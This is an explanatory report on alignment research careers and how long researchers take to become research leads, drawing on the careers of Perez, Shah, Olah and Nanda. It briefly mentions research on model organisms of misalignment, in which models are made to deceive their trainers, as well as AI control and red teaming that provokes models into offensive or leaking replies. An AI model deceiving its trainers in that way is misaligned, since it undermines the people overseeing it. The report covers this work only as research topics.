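# How long alignment researchers take to become independent research leads

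## What a research lead is and how the path to becoming one is timed

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out when they don't. In experimental work, a team takes an existing model, looks for a particular kind of failure and tries out remedies. Theoretical work involves figuring out which properties a safe system would need and how to check for them. Many people call this work "technical AI safety", a wider term that also covers work such as preventing the misuse of models. Most counts of the field use the wider term.

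Alignment research is young as a paid occupation. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and about three quarters of the organisations on his list were founded in 2021 or later. The totals are rough guesses that McAleese made after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. *AI safety technical research*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also gives an estimate of 300 for 2022, with a 90% range of 76 to 536. Figures for earlier years rely mostly on memory. One reader of McAleese's analysis recalled at most 30 people doing such work in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own model's figure of about 50 was too high. By any of these estimates, very few of the people who lead alignment research today can have been paid to do it for much more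 than a decade.

Some alignment researchers work on teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build AI models, and others in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell leads. Others work at nonprofits, including Redwood Research and FAR.AI, or at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute has the largest headcount on McAleese's list, with 50 people to Anthropic's 40, though some readers thought his company figures were too low. A few researchers work independently, sometimes from shared offices in London or Berkeley.

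### Leads and contributors

80,000 Hours divides people who do alignment research into research leads and contributors. Leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while contributors mainly carry out the research. In experimental work, a contributor has to be a very good programmer. A lead programs less but needs a stronger grasp of theory and better judgment about what to work on. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), which 80,000 Hours drew on for much of its article, distinguishes the roles by what an organisation hopes to get from each person. It hopes that a lead will choose good projects and that a contributor will execute them quickly. Rogers-Smith adds that the two jobs can't be separated completely, because leads still have to execute a little and contributors still have to choose how a project should continue.

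Job titles don't reliably distinguish research leads from contributors. In 2022 DeepMind had research scientists and research engineers, and required a doctorate only of the scientists, but an engineer could also lead a project after persuading a manager and some collaborators. Other labs gave everyone the same title, "Member of Technical Staff". According to 80,000 Hours, the boundary between leads and contributors has been getting blurrier at some large labs, and contributors do become leads. The change is hard to date because it may happen without a promotion or an announcement. Often the best available evidence is that a person founded a team, or that an employer's page began to describe them as running one.

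Both guides report that most leads have doctorates. Neither gives a count, and because one guide leans so heavily on the other, this is closer to one observation than to two. The explanation they offer is plausible enough: a doctorate provides years of practice at setting a research direction and following it. But Rogers-Smith could also name ten people without doctorates who, in April 2022, were doing a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding. In a field of roughly 300, most of them presumably not leads, ten is not a negligible number. (He thought it plausible that several of the ten would do much better work five years later if they went and got the doctorate.)

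Theoretical alignment research has hardly any contributor posts. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of them at only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and 80,000 Hours later guessed that most were doctoral places in universities. So someone who wants to do theory outside a university may have to come up with their own research questions almost from the start.

Descriptions of what research leads do often mention a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions and methods that guides several projects over years. Anthropic's notice for a *Research Manager, Interpretability* outlines the agenda of its interpretability team, which tries to work out how language models function internally. Single units inside a network are hard to interpret because the network packs more concepts into its units than it has units, an effect the team calls superposition. The team therefore looked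 for ways to break a model down into more readable components, found millions of them in one version of Claude, and then used such components to trace how a later version plans ahead or reasons in several steps. A contributor could spend a year on any one of those projects, but someone had to judge that the whole sequence was likely to be worth pursuing.

The judgment behind that kind of bet is called research taste, a sense of which questions, experiments and directions are worth the time. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term to mean, roughly, choosing good problems. Neel Nanda (2025), in the series that opens with *How I Think About My Research Process*, applies it to every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to chase and which experiment would distinguish two explanations. Nanda thinks that taste is mostly learned, and that it is learned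 slowly because the feedback is slow. A researcher can find out within hours or days that an experiment was bad, but finding out that the problem was bad can take months, sometimes years. If Nanda is right, the ability that leads need most is also the one they get the fewest chances per year to practise, which is some reason to expect a limit on how short the path can be.

### What "senior" can mean

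People call a researcher senior for choosing their own questions, for supervising others, or for controlling a budget or an organisation. Some jobs involve all three. In April 2026 FAR.AI advertised for a *Research Lead* (2026) who would set an agenda, build and run a team to pursue it, and direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers extending the same agenda. FAR.AI discourages applicants who would rather work alone, and refers people with less leadership experience to a research scientist post on one of its existing agendas. It doesn't require a doctorate or a set number of years of experience, but it does look for experience of leading or mentoring, which can be informal.

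Many people meet only part of the definition of a research lead. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has his own row in McAleese's list with a headcount of one, so he has an agenda but nobody to supervise.

Managing a research team without leading its research is also a recognised job. The manager in Anthropic's interpretability notice looks after execution, careers, performance and hiring, and works alongside a research lead who is formally an "individual contributor", the corporate term for someone who manages no staff (not a research contributor in the sense above). The manager has some part in discussions of direction, but the lead's role is to supply the research ideas. Anthropic's *Team Manager, Alignment RL* (2025) describes the same pairing on a team that develops alignment techniques. Another Anthropic notice, for a *Research Manager, Interpretability*, presents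 the pairing as the company's preference but acknowledges that other ways of dividing the work have succeeded.

Fellowships, which are months-long mentored research programmes outside a degree, have produced a similar role. MATS, a large fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors, employs research managers to keep its fellows productive. MATS describes them as working on many projects without being the main person driving any of them. One of them, Daniel Filan, did a doctorate in AI under Stuart Russell, decided against a research career, and took up research management because he liked being around research. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) calls people with this profile "amplifiers": they are competent enough to be useful researchers, are at their best when managing people and projects, and often work as deputy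 to someone with stronger research taste.

Running an organisation is even further removed from research. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, found that leadership posts mostly required management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills mattered little. At FAR.AI, the *Head of Engineering (Research)* manages the leads of the research teams and is responsible for delivery and execution.

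The number of years it takes to become senior depends on whether seniority means leading research or being independent. A research lead, in the strict sense, decides which questions a group works on and supervises the people who work on them. Supervising here means guiding the research, so the leads at Anthropic qualify even if a manager conducts the performance reviews. A researcher is independent once they choose their own questions and have the money or position to pursue them, with or without a team. Someone living on grants can be independent for years without ever becoming a lead. The director of a nonprofit may run a large budget and not be a research lead either.

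### When the clock starts

The count can also start at different points, most obviously the first degree, the start of a doctorate, entry into alignment, or the first alignment job. Entry is when a person first starts full-time or funded alignment work, and a doctorate counts as entry once its subject is alignment.

A hypothetical researcher begins a doctorate in machine learning in 2016, shifts its focus to alignment in 2018, joins a company lab in 2021 and leads a team there in 2023. She took seven years to become a lead counting from the start of her doctorate, five from entering alignment, and two from starting her first job. All three figures are correct, so someone could choose among them to argue that the field promotes people quickly or slowly. Counting from her first degree would give at least seven years and quite possibly more, because people often do something else between that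 degree and a doctorate. 80,000 Hours warns that a person may need a year or two as a research assistant to get the publications and references that a good doctoral programme asks for.

The end point also depends on what counts as independence. Suppose she had a scholarship and a supervisor who let her pick her own questions from 2020 onwards. Then she was arguably independent two years after entry and a year before her first lab job.

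Any starting point for the count leaves something out. Counting from the first job ignores a doctorate, which may have taken four to six years and supplied most of the training. Counting from the start of a doctorate excludes everyone who never began one. Entry into the field is probably the best single choice for comparing routes, since every alignment researcher has an entry date, but it understates the training of people who come late from other sciences. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in less than a year, and a physicist who does so already has long research experience that a count from entry omits. A figure of "three years from entry" means something quite different for that physicist than for a person straight out of a first degree, so it needs to be reported together with earlier research experience.

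### Why the length matters, and whose careers can show it

In interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS heard that organisations have too few people able to supervise newcomers. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a related difficulty, finding people who can own and lead work independently. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, whereas the whole field had about 300 people in 2022. If all 300 had stayed and were now supervising, contributors included, each would have about seven or eight of this year's fellows. This estimate is crude, since fellowships are short and some supervisors arrive already experienced from other fields, but it gives a rough idea of the mismatch and of why it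 matters whether a newcomer takes two years or seven to become a supervisor.

In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor Barnes (2025) lists the profiles that leaders of AI safety organisations found hardest to hire. These include chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Mandarin speakers, but not research leads. The list suggests that a faster supply of research leads would leave other gaps open. It doesn't show that supervisors are plentiful, because Barnes asked about hiring needs in general, including operations and policy.

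The dates in this section come from seven careers. Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah became leads after doctorates, while Chris Olah and Neel Nanda did so inside company labs without one. John Wentworth built an independent agenda on grants, and Evan Hubinger and Marius Hobbhahn rose through small nonprofits. These one or two people per route are not a random sample. They were chosen because their own pages, their employers' pages or their interviews record when things happened. All seven succeeded, so their histories can't show how many others took the same route and gave up (survivorship bias) or are still on it (right-censoring). People whose careers are this well documented are also likely to be more prominent than the average research lead, and may well have risen faster.

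## Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah: leading after a doctorate

Ethan Perez leads a safety team at Anthropic, and Rohin Shah heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Both finished a doctorate before taking a company job. Perez was leading a company team no more than five and a half years after starting his doctorate. Shah may have taken up to eleven years. His figure is higher partly because he spent about three of those years on a subject unrelated to alignment, and partly because it's hard to tell when he became a lead at DeepMind.

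### Ethan Perez

Perez studied computer science at Rice University. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he found the organisation's careers advice as an undergraduate. After reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the long-term risks of advanced AI, he decided to look into the subject more closely. He then took an internship at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, where he published his first research. He nearly delayed his doctorate to start a robotics company with a friend from the lab, but chose the doctorate after a last-minute call with an 80,000 Hours adviser.

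Perez started at New York University in about autumn 2018. This estimate counts back from April 2022, when he was in his fourth and final year and about to join Anthropic, according to the notice for a talk he gave that month, *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences* (2022).

It is harder to say when Perez's doctoral work became alignment research. His thesis, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), credits a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as its inspiration. They proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In one chapter, which is recognisably a step towards this, Perez and his collaborators trained models to pick out the sentences of a passage that would best convince another model of a given answer.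 Another chapter presents retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Most people would call that ordinary language-processing research. A third shows that researchers don't choose prompts very well when they have only a handful of examples. In the last, one language model writes questions that provoke another into giving offensive replies or leaking private data, a technique called red teaming.

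Perez added a retrospective to each of these chapters, except the one on red teaming, to connect the work to misaligned objectives or human preferences. Alignment was therefore probably not the explicit subject of those projects from the start. He entered alignment research sometime between 2018 and October 2021, when he received funding specifically for it.

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It recommended $425,800 for projects on misalignment in language models, which Perez would lead, and he planned to hire and supervise four engineers. It then added $463,693 over 18 months. If the hiring went roughly to plan, Perez became a research lead about three years into his doctorate. In his thesis, he thanks the foundation for a grant that let him hire collaborators during his last year. The Inside View's *Ethan Perez* lists three projects from before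 his move to Anthropic: the red teaming work, a method for training models on written feedback, and the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse than smaller ones.

Perez joined Anthropic as a research scientist in 2022 and kept up some work with Sam Bowman's group in New York, as he mentions in Underline's *Ethan Perez*. By April 2024 he was leading a team at Anthropic, though he could have started leading at any time in the previous two years. Michaël Trazzi (2024), introducing a podcast episode, said the team studied "model organisms of misalignment", meaning models in which researchers deliberately produce a dangerous failure, such as tricking the people who train them, so they can study it. As of late 2026, the team works on adversarial robustness (making safeguards hold up against people who try to break them), AI control (preventing harm even from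 a model that is trying to cause it) and other areas of safety, according to MATS's *Ethan Perez*.

### Rohin Shah

Shah began his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do. He joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, so he joined in 2017 or 2018. He then worked on AI systems that learn to help a person without initially knowing what the person wants. He also wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter on new research in the field. He finished his doctorate in 2020 and then joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team as a research scientist.

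It is unclear exactly when Shah moved into leadership at DeepMind. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, introduced him as a researcher on the safety team without a leadership title, though they may have left one out. In an interview recorded on 4 December 2025, Wiblin introduced him as head of AGI Safety and Alignment. Shah now manages other leads, including Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team.

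Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Shah has moved DeepMind in safer directions largely as a technical adviser whom the company's decision-makers trust, a role that takes a lot of time away from research. Shah seems to have wanted this role. In 2023 he told Wiblin and Harris that he expected to have most of his impact by advising a lab, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems.

| | Perez | Shah |
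|---|---|---|
| Start of doctorate | about autumn 2018 | 2014 |
| Entry into alignment | between 2018 and October 2021 | 2017 or 2018 |
| First company job in alignment | 2022 | 2020 at the earliest |
| Leading at a company by | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| Years from start of doctorate | up to 5½ | up to 11 |
| Years from entry | up to 2½–5½ | up to about 8 |
| Years from first company job | up to 2 | up to 6 |

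The two columns measure slightly different things, because Perez leads one team while Shah heads a unit that contains several. A fairer comparison would use the date Shah first led a single project or team, which could be years before 2025. Perez's figures would also be lower if the count ended at his 2021 grant.

### What the doctorates supplied and what they cost

Perez describes his supervision in unusual detail in his acknowledgements. He writes that he learned a great deal from hearing his two supervisors, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, criticise each other's ideas in the belief that the ideas were his. Kiela taught him to work on problems that matter, and Cho to work on problems that will still matter in the future. Together these lessons come close to describing research taste, and he could learn them in conversation instead of spending six months on each bad idea.

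He credits Irving, who mentored him during an internship at DeepMind, with showing him how to connect his research to long-term problems. He also credits Christiano, Jan Leike, Adam Gleave and others in the safety community with helping him understand the alignment problem. The doctorate gave him several years to seek these people out. Fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy presumably made it easier for him to follow his own interests.

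Shah used his freedom more drastically, switching to a new subject in his fourth year. A research engineer at a company would probably have to change jobs to do the same. But Shah also needed somewhere to study the new subject, and he told Wiblin and Harris that CHAI had been basically the one place to do a doctorate on safety, and that he had been lucky.

A doctorate also produces papers, which Nanda calls "a portable credential" because a good one counts wherever its author wrote it. He thinks a well-known university still helps, mostly by making busy people more willing to read the work. The degree itself probably counted for more when Perez and Shah were students. Leike, then at DeepMind, recommended machine learning doctorates in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) because the field most lacked people with one or with equivalent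 experience. By 2023, however, Shah described the bottleneck as people who could lead research projects or build a team.

The most visible cost is Shah's three years on program synthesis. I would be too simple to write them all off, however.

Shah was learning to do research in those years. He finished his doctorate in six years, the upper end of the usual range, so changing subject can't have added more than about two years. Newcomers can also avoid this delay more easily now. Shah said in 2023 that a doctorate on safety had become much more feasible than when he was a student.

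A newer worry is that students lack access to the best models. Shah thought this was a real handicap for research that uses AI systems to help oversee other AI systems, but much less of one for interpretability or red teaming, where researchers could still learn plenty from small models. Perez got around this because OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-3 and free credits to use it.

### Gleave's case for doing one

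*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) makes the fullest argument for the doctorate. It mainly gives the opinion of Gleave, who did his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and co-founded FAR.AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. He doesn't think most people in the field need a doctorate, and says that someone who wants to be an excellent research contributor will learn faster as an engineer on a great team. His argument for the doctorate applies to people who want to lead, and he estimates that they typically need around five years to acquire the skills.

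The argument is that students learn to judge ideas faster with a mentor's feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising it is. A student who proposes an idea every week gets far more practice than someone who has to finish each project to find out whether the idea was good. Students can also learn to predict the judgment of several researchers, and once they disagree with their supervisor for good reasons, they are on the way to leading. They also have three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, which is enough to try two or more ambitious agendas.

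Gleave considers the alternatives weaker on these points. Independent researchers usually lack a mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Contributors in company labs often work on agendas set by more senior people. Alignment nonprofits also often have fixed agendas, and their staff are often too junior to mentor well.

Perez's career fits this account closely, including the two supervisors who disagreed in front of him. Gleave concedes that a doctorate does very little to teach students whether a result matters for safety, and Perez's career supports this too. Gleave advises students to learn this elsewhere, for example by interning with a safety team, as Perez did. Shah solved the same problem by moving to a research centre devoted to safety.

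Neither career shows that the doctorate caused the success. Perez was his engineering school's outstanding senior and had published before he started his doctorate, so he might have done well on any route. Gleave acknowledges that admissions may explain much of why doctoral students turn out to be good researchers. He also says that doctorates have a better track record than most alternatives, but gives no figures. The advice also comes from a small group of people. 80,000 Hours tells readers of its guide that a place on a top-ten machine learning doctorate would put them on track to lead, and it thanks both Gleave and Shah for reviewing the guide. Gleave took his idea of a research lead from Shah, who had written in *FAQ* (2021) that such posts typically go to people with doctorates, though he noted several leads who had none.

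One reader of Gleave's essay objected that many doctorates teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, so almost any other job would be better preparation than a doctorate under a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that students should question a supervisor's current students before accepting a place. But he thought even a mediocre doctorate drills in habits he often found missing in the safety community, such as comparing against a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals. Another reader said that almost everyone they knew who didn't want a doctorate had personal reasons or thought there wasn't time. This reader didn't want to become depressed. Gleave accepted that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but suspected that independent researchers, and staff at some alignment nonprofits, may fare no better.

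### Whether there is time

The most serious difficulty is Gleave's own estimate that becoming a lead takes five years. He grants that this path looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, within that time. If transformative AI were ten years away, he thought, a new lead would still have about five years to contribute.

A reader replied that someone who expects transformative AI *within* ten years, rather than *in* ten years, has to allow for it arriving next year, and should perhaps start research immediately. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a doctorate made a person's work three times as good, doing that work for half as long could still be the better choice.

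Suppose that transformative AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, is equally likely to arrive in any given year, with even odds of arriving within ten years, and that only research done before it arrives counts. By a rough calculation, someone who trains for five years has about a 71% chance of finishing in time, and can then expect as many useful years as someone who starts work today. If training triples the quality of their research, training first is worth about 2.1 times as much as starting now, and it remains worthwhile until the even-odds date is about three years away. If training improves quality by half, it is worthwhile only when that date is more than about eight and a half years away.

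So the answer depends at least as much on the gain from training as on the forecast, and the factor of three was a guess. It also has to be a gain over what the same person would have learned in five years of work, which makes three look high to me

Doctoral students spend most of their time on research, but the calculation treats their years of training as worthless. Someone whose doctorate is on alignment contributes throughout. Perez spent his final year running funded alignment projects, so he lost little by the delay. By this standard, Shah's first three years were a true delay.

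### Nanda's position, and leaving early

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin told Nanda it was hard to imagine that spending four to six years on a thesis was the best move in AI right now. Nanda, who has no doctorate, called the question complicated. He refuses to forecast publicly when AGI will arrive, but thinks it could plausibly come very soon, in ten to twenty years, or much later. He wants much of the field's effort to go into preparing for an early arrival, and some into work that will take five years or more to become useful. By that reasoning, a few people should still start doctorates.

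His main point is that students don't have to finish a doctorate. He sees it as an environment for learning and gaining skills, which a student should leave when a better one turns up. Taking a year's leave is often easy, and dropping out is sometimes the right choice. If a serious organisation offers a research job that the student expects to go better than the doctorate, the doctorate has already served its purpose.

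Nanda's example is Josh Engels, who was doing a doctorate in interpretability and had already produced work that Nanda thought was fantastic. Nanda persuaded him to drop out a few years early and join the team at DeepMind. Nanda admits he is very biased about whether this was the right decision, since he gained a colleague. Engels had also shown his ability before he left, so his case is much better evidence for leaving a doctorate early than for never starting one.

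Nanda does think a university is often the better place to learn to set new research agendas, which the field still needs people to do. Supervisors often let students work on whatever they want, while managers in industry are less tolerant. Some of the people he respects who recommend doctorates give this as a crucial reason. But the freedom comes with little support, and he knows many people it made miserable as well as some who loved it. Company researchers tend to have less autonomy but more resources, and they learn more engineering.

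He thinks that differences between individual teams usually matter more than any of this. Managing people well is a separate skill from doing good research, and the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. He has heard of some who try to delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them. He advises talking candidly with a supervisor's students, and staying away if they have bad things to say, however good the supervisor's reputation.

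Perez and Shah both finished their doctorates, and it isn't obvious that either should have left early. In his last year Perez had a grant, his own research questions and hired collaborators, which is more independence than most companies would give a new recruit. After graduating, he set an agenda at Anthropic, where he co-wrote the case for studying model organisms of misalignment and recruited people to work on it. Shah had only just changed subject in 2018, when DeepMind was asking for a doctorate or equivalent experience, so leaving then would have been a bigger risk than it was for Engels. People who leave early depend on employers who will hire them for their papers alone. They also give up some of the unsupervised years that Nanda considers good training for setting an agenda, and Engels left too recently for his career to show how much that matters.

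## Chris Olah and Neel Nanda: leading in company labs without a doctorate

Chris Olah and Neel Nanda became research leads in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers can read every number in a trained network, but nobody chose those numbers by hand, so they have to figure out what the numbers represent and how the network uses them to get from an input to an answer.

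Neither Olah nor Nanda has a doctorate, and Olah has no degree. Olah founded a team at OpenAI in about 2018, three or four years after he joined Google Brain, the deep learning group that later became part of Google DeepMind. Nanda took over a team at Google DeepMind in about 2023, roughly three years after finishing his first degree. Both took less time than the roughly five years that Adam Gleave thinks people typically need to learn to lead.

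### Chris Olah

Olah dropped out of university to support an acquaintance through a criminal trial, which ended in an acquittal. He told Rob Wiblin, in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), that he worked on 3D printers during long lulls in the case. In 2012 he won $100,000 from the Thiel Fellowship, which pays talented young people to pursue something other than a four-year degree, according to Fortune (2026). Olah thinks the endorsement mattered more to him than the money, because the adults who had opposed his plans changed their minds once somebody had given him $100,000 to carry them out.

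About a year into the fellowship he switched to machine learning. His main collaborator on the printers had dropped out, and Michael Nielsen, whom he knew in Toronto, was running seminars as practice for a textbook on neural networks. For six months to a year, Nielsen treated him more or less as a graduate student. Olah says this helped him mature a lot as a researcher.

He then began writing to labs to ask to visit. When Yoshua Bengio advertised for doctoral students, Olah spent about a week on a single email to him and won a place, but didn't take it. He also gave talks on some results that he calls very modestly interesting. After one of these talks, at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which was repeatedly extended and lasted two years.

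Google Brain had about 30 people at the time. Olah helped with other people's projects, but mostly he tried to see what neural networks were doing, and a lot of what he tried didn't work well. In 2015 his colleague Alex Mordvintsev found that repeatedly altering an image to make one layer of a network respond more strongly produced hallucinatory pictures full of dogs and slugs. Olah put aside his other work to pursue this. He was the second author of the article that introduced the technique as DeepDream, and he and his collaborators later developed it into a tool for seeing what individual parts of a network respond to.

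Olah probably spent three or four years at Google, but the dates are uncertain. Fortune reports that he started in 2015 and stayed for three years, Wiblin gives four years in his introduction, and Olah himself guessed five or six. He is very unlikely to have started before 2014, since he only took up machine learning in about 2013 and then spent months with Nielsen. A stay of five or six years would therefore leave very little time for OpenAI, which he left in December 2020.

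By the end of it he had what he describes as a very idiosyncratic vision for interpretability, and he wanted to build a group around it that would publish its findings as it went. His manager and Dean were supportive, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. So Olah went to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team, the first group he is on record as directing. Under its "circuits" agenda, the team tried to understand neural networks completely by reading whole algorithms off the connections between their parts. He then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, and his own page, *Christopher Olah*, lists him as a co-founder. Nanda worked under him there.

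If the internship counts as his entry into alignment, Olah became a lead after three or four years. That reading is slightly generous, because few people in 2015 would have called this work alignment research. Olah told Wiblin that he cares about the question both for safety reasons and because he just wants to know the answer.

The Thiel Fellowship let Olah work on whatever he wanted for two years, so by this report's definition he was independent in 2012, when he knew almost no machine learning. The freedom became much more useful once he had people to learn from. Counting his time with Nielsen and the internship, he had two and a half to three years of guidance from experienced researchers, about as much as a student gets in the first half of a doctorate.

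Olah also had a rare combination of skills. By his own account, he may for a while have been the best in the world at combining drawing with machine learning, though he wasn't exceptional at either alone. His early contributions were largely illustrations that made complicated ideas clear. He was also trying to understand neural networks from the inside, which few others were doing and most researchers undervalued. He describes working on something undervalued as trying to beat the market.

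Olah doesn't recommend his route to many people. He thinks almost everyone who emails him to ask whether to go to university should go, because few people work hard without someone making them. The best test he knows of whether someone will is whether they have already finished a large project of their own because they wanted to. Skipping university also makes it harder to work in the US, since nearly all work visas require a degree. Olah had to get a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". He is more neutral on doctorates, and tells people to compare the particular groups they could join and ask where they would learn most.

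### Lab residencies and company fellowships

Olah never held a residency. Google launched the Google Brain Residency in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016, according to *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017). The program in effect offered a larger group what Dean had offered Olah personally. Dean and Phillips's list of the residents' early papers includes one by Augustus Odena, Olah and Jon Shlens, with only Odena marked as a resident, so Olah was already working with residents as a colleague.

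The residency lasted 12 months. Residents had degrees ranging from a bachelor's to a doctorate, in subjects from computer science to biology, and some had worked in industry for years. Each worked with mentors from the Brain team, and Google was flexible about the pairings. In *My Year at Brain*, Raffel wrote that the most accurate description he had heard of the residency was a year of a PhD, spent at Brain instead of a university. For a beginner it was like the first year without the classes, and for someone who had already published it was more like a later year.

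Residents seem to have had a lot of freedom. Google's programme page quotes a physicist who had "complete control" over his research, and *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) quotes Melody Guan, who enjoyed choosing her own topics. Google was using these quotations to recruit, so they presumably show the programme at its best. The residents were productive, though, and submitted 21 papers to conferences in the first seven months.

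Metz and Liu had been residents, and a year later one was a research associate at Google and the other a software engineer. According to the same post, many of their group were staying at Brain as full-time employees, while others were starting doctorates at universities such as Stanford and Berkeley, so the residency didn't replace a doctorate for everyone. Guan, who had planned to do a doctorate in statistics, was starting one in computer science because of the residency. By late 2019 the programme had grown from 27 residents to nearly 100, and Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, again reported that many had become full-time Google researchers. Google didn't say in either account what share of residents stayed, so "many" could mean a fifth or two thirds.

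The Google residency covered machine learning in general. In 2026 a newcomer to alignment is more likely to look at the Anthropic Fellows Program, which lasts four months, a third as long as the residency. Fellows work on an empirical question that fits Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. They mostly use open models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems, and aim to finish with a paper or something similar. Anthropic pays them $3,850 a week and provides a desk in Berkeley or London and about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning.

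More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time to work on AI safety. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25 to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received offers, which is consistent with that figure. The share who publish seems to have dropped, from over 80% in the notice for the mid-2026 cohorts to over 65% in the autumn, but the newest fellows may not have had time to publish, and Anthropic may have changed what it counts. The programme has also broadened, with USC Viterbi listing tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning alongside safety and security for January 2027, so not every future fellow will be entering alignment.

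A conversion rate of a third is high for a four-month programme with no formal requirements. Anthropic picks both the fellows and the employees, so the rate partly reflects good initial selection. But most of the jobs are presumably for contributors, not leads, and fellows who pick a project from a mentor's list get less practice at finding questions than a Google resident with a year to choose their own research. It is too early to know how many fellows will lead, since one who started in early 2025 and matched Nanda's pace would take over a team in about 2028.

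### Neel Nanda

Nanda graduated in pure mathematics from Cambridge in 2020, according to his *About Me*. As a student he interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading. The pandemic made his plan to do a master's look doubtful, and he had an offer from Jane Street. He told 80,000 Hours that it took him far too long to notice he had more than two options. A call with one of the organisation's careers advisers annoyed him at the time, because the adviser kept telling him to do AI safety, but it put him in touch with researchers whose work made sense to him.

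Nanda spent a year finding out whether alignment research was for him, with internships at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He didn't much enjoy any of them or take to the research areas, but he came away convinced that the problem was real and that he could do useful work on it.

Olah then offered Nanda a job as the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team, probably in 2021, since Nanda had been in the subfield for about four years by September 2025. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said Olah's work on image models had first made him think neural networks might be understandable. He found interpretability fun in a way that the internships hadn't been, and has worked on it ever since.

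At some point Nanda left Anthropic to work independently. Daniel Filan, who had supervised one of his internships, interviewed him for AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. Filan said that Nanda was doing his own research and producing resources to help build the field, and that he would join DeepMind's language model interpretability team around the time the episode came out in February 2023. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists him as first author of a paper from about this period, which appeared at a major conference in 2023. He had studied a small network trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and worked out from its weights that it had learned an unexpectedly elegant algorithm based on Fourier transforms.

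Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. A few months later the team's lead unexpectedly stepped down, and Nanda took over, most likely in 2023. He says he came to run the team "by accident". He didn't know if he would be good at it, but he thought that at worst he would do a poor job and step down, and DeepMind would pick someone else.

In September 2025 Nanda was 26, led a team of about eight and had mentored about 50 junior researchers. Seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies, and several others had roles in government or regulation. MATS's *Neel Nanda* lists him as a senior research scientist. DeepMind still required a doctorate for that kind of post in 2022.

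He has also changed direction since taking over. He began by hoping to understand networks more or less fully, but has become more pessimistic about that since mid-2024. He now does less basic science and more work on practical problems, such as monitoring the systems that companies have deployed. This change is some evidence that he leads the research independently and didn't just fill a management vacancy.

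### How far luck explains it

When Wiblin asked Nanda how he had done so much so early, Nanda said it was mostly luck, and that more people should give this answer. He said he had entered a tiny field just as it started to grow, that he was good at taking opportunities, and that he really enjoys supervising people. He also mentioned, with a laugh, that he hadn't spent five years on a doctorate.

The timing clearly mattered. Wiblin estimated that the subfield had a handful of people in about 2020 and potentially hundreds by 2025. In a field growing that fast, someone with two years' experience soon has more than nearly everyone else. Nanda compares it to joining a start-up early, where people become senior in ways "not actually that related to how good you are".

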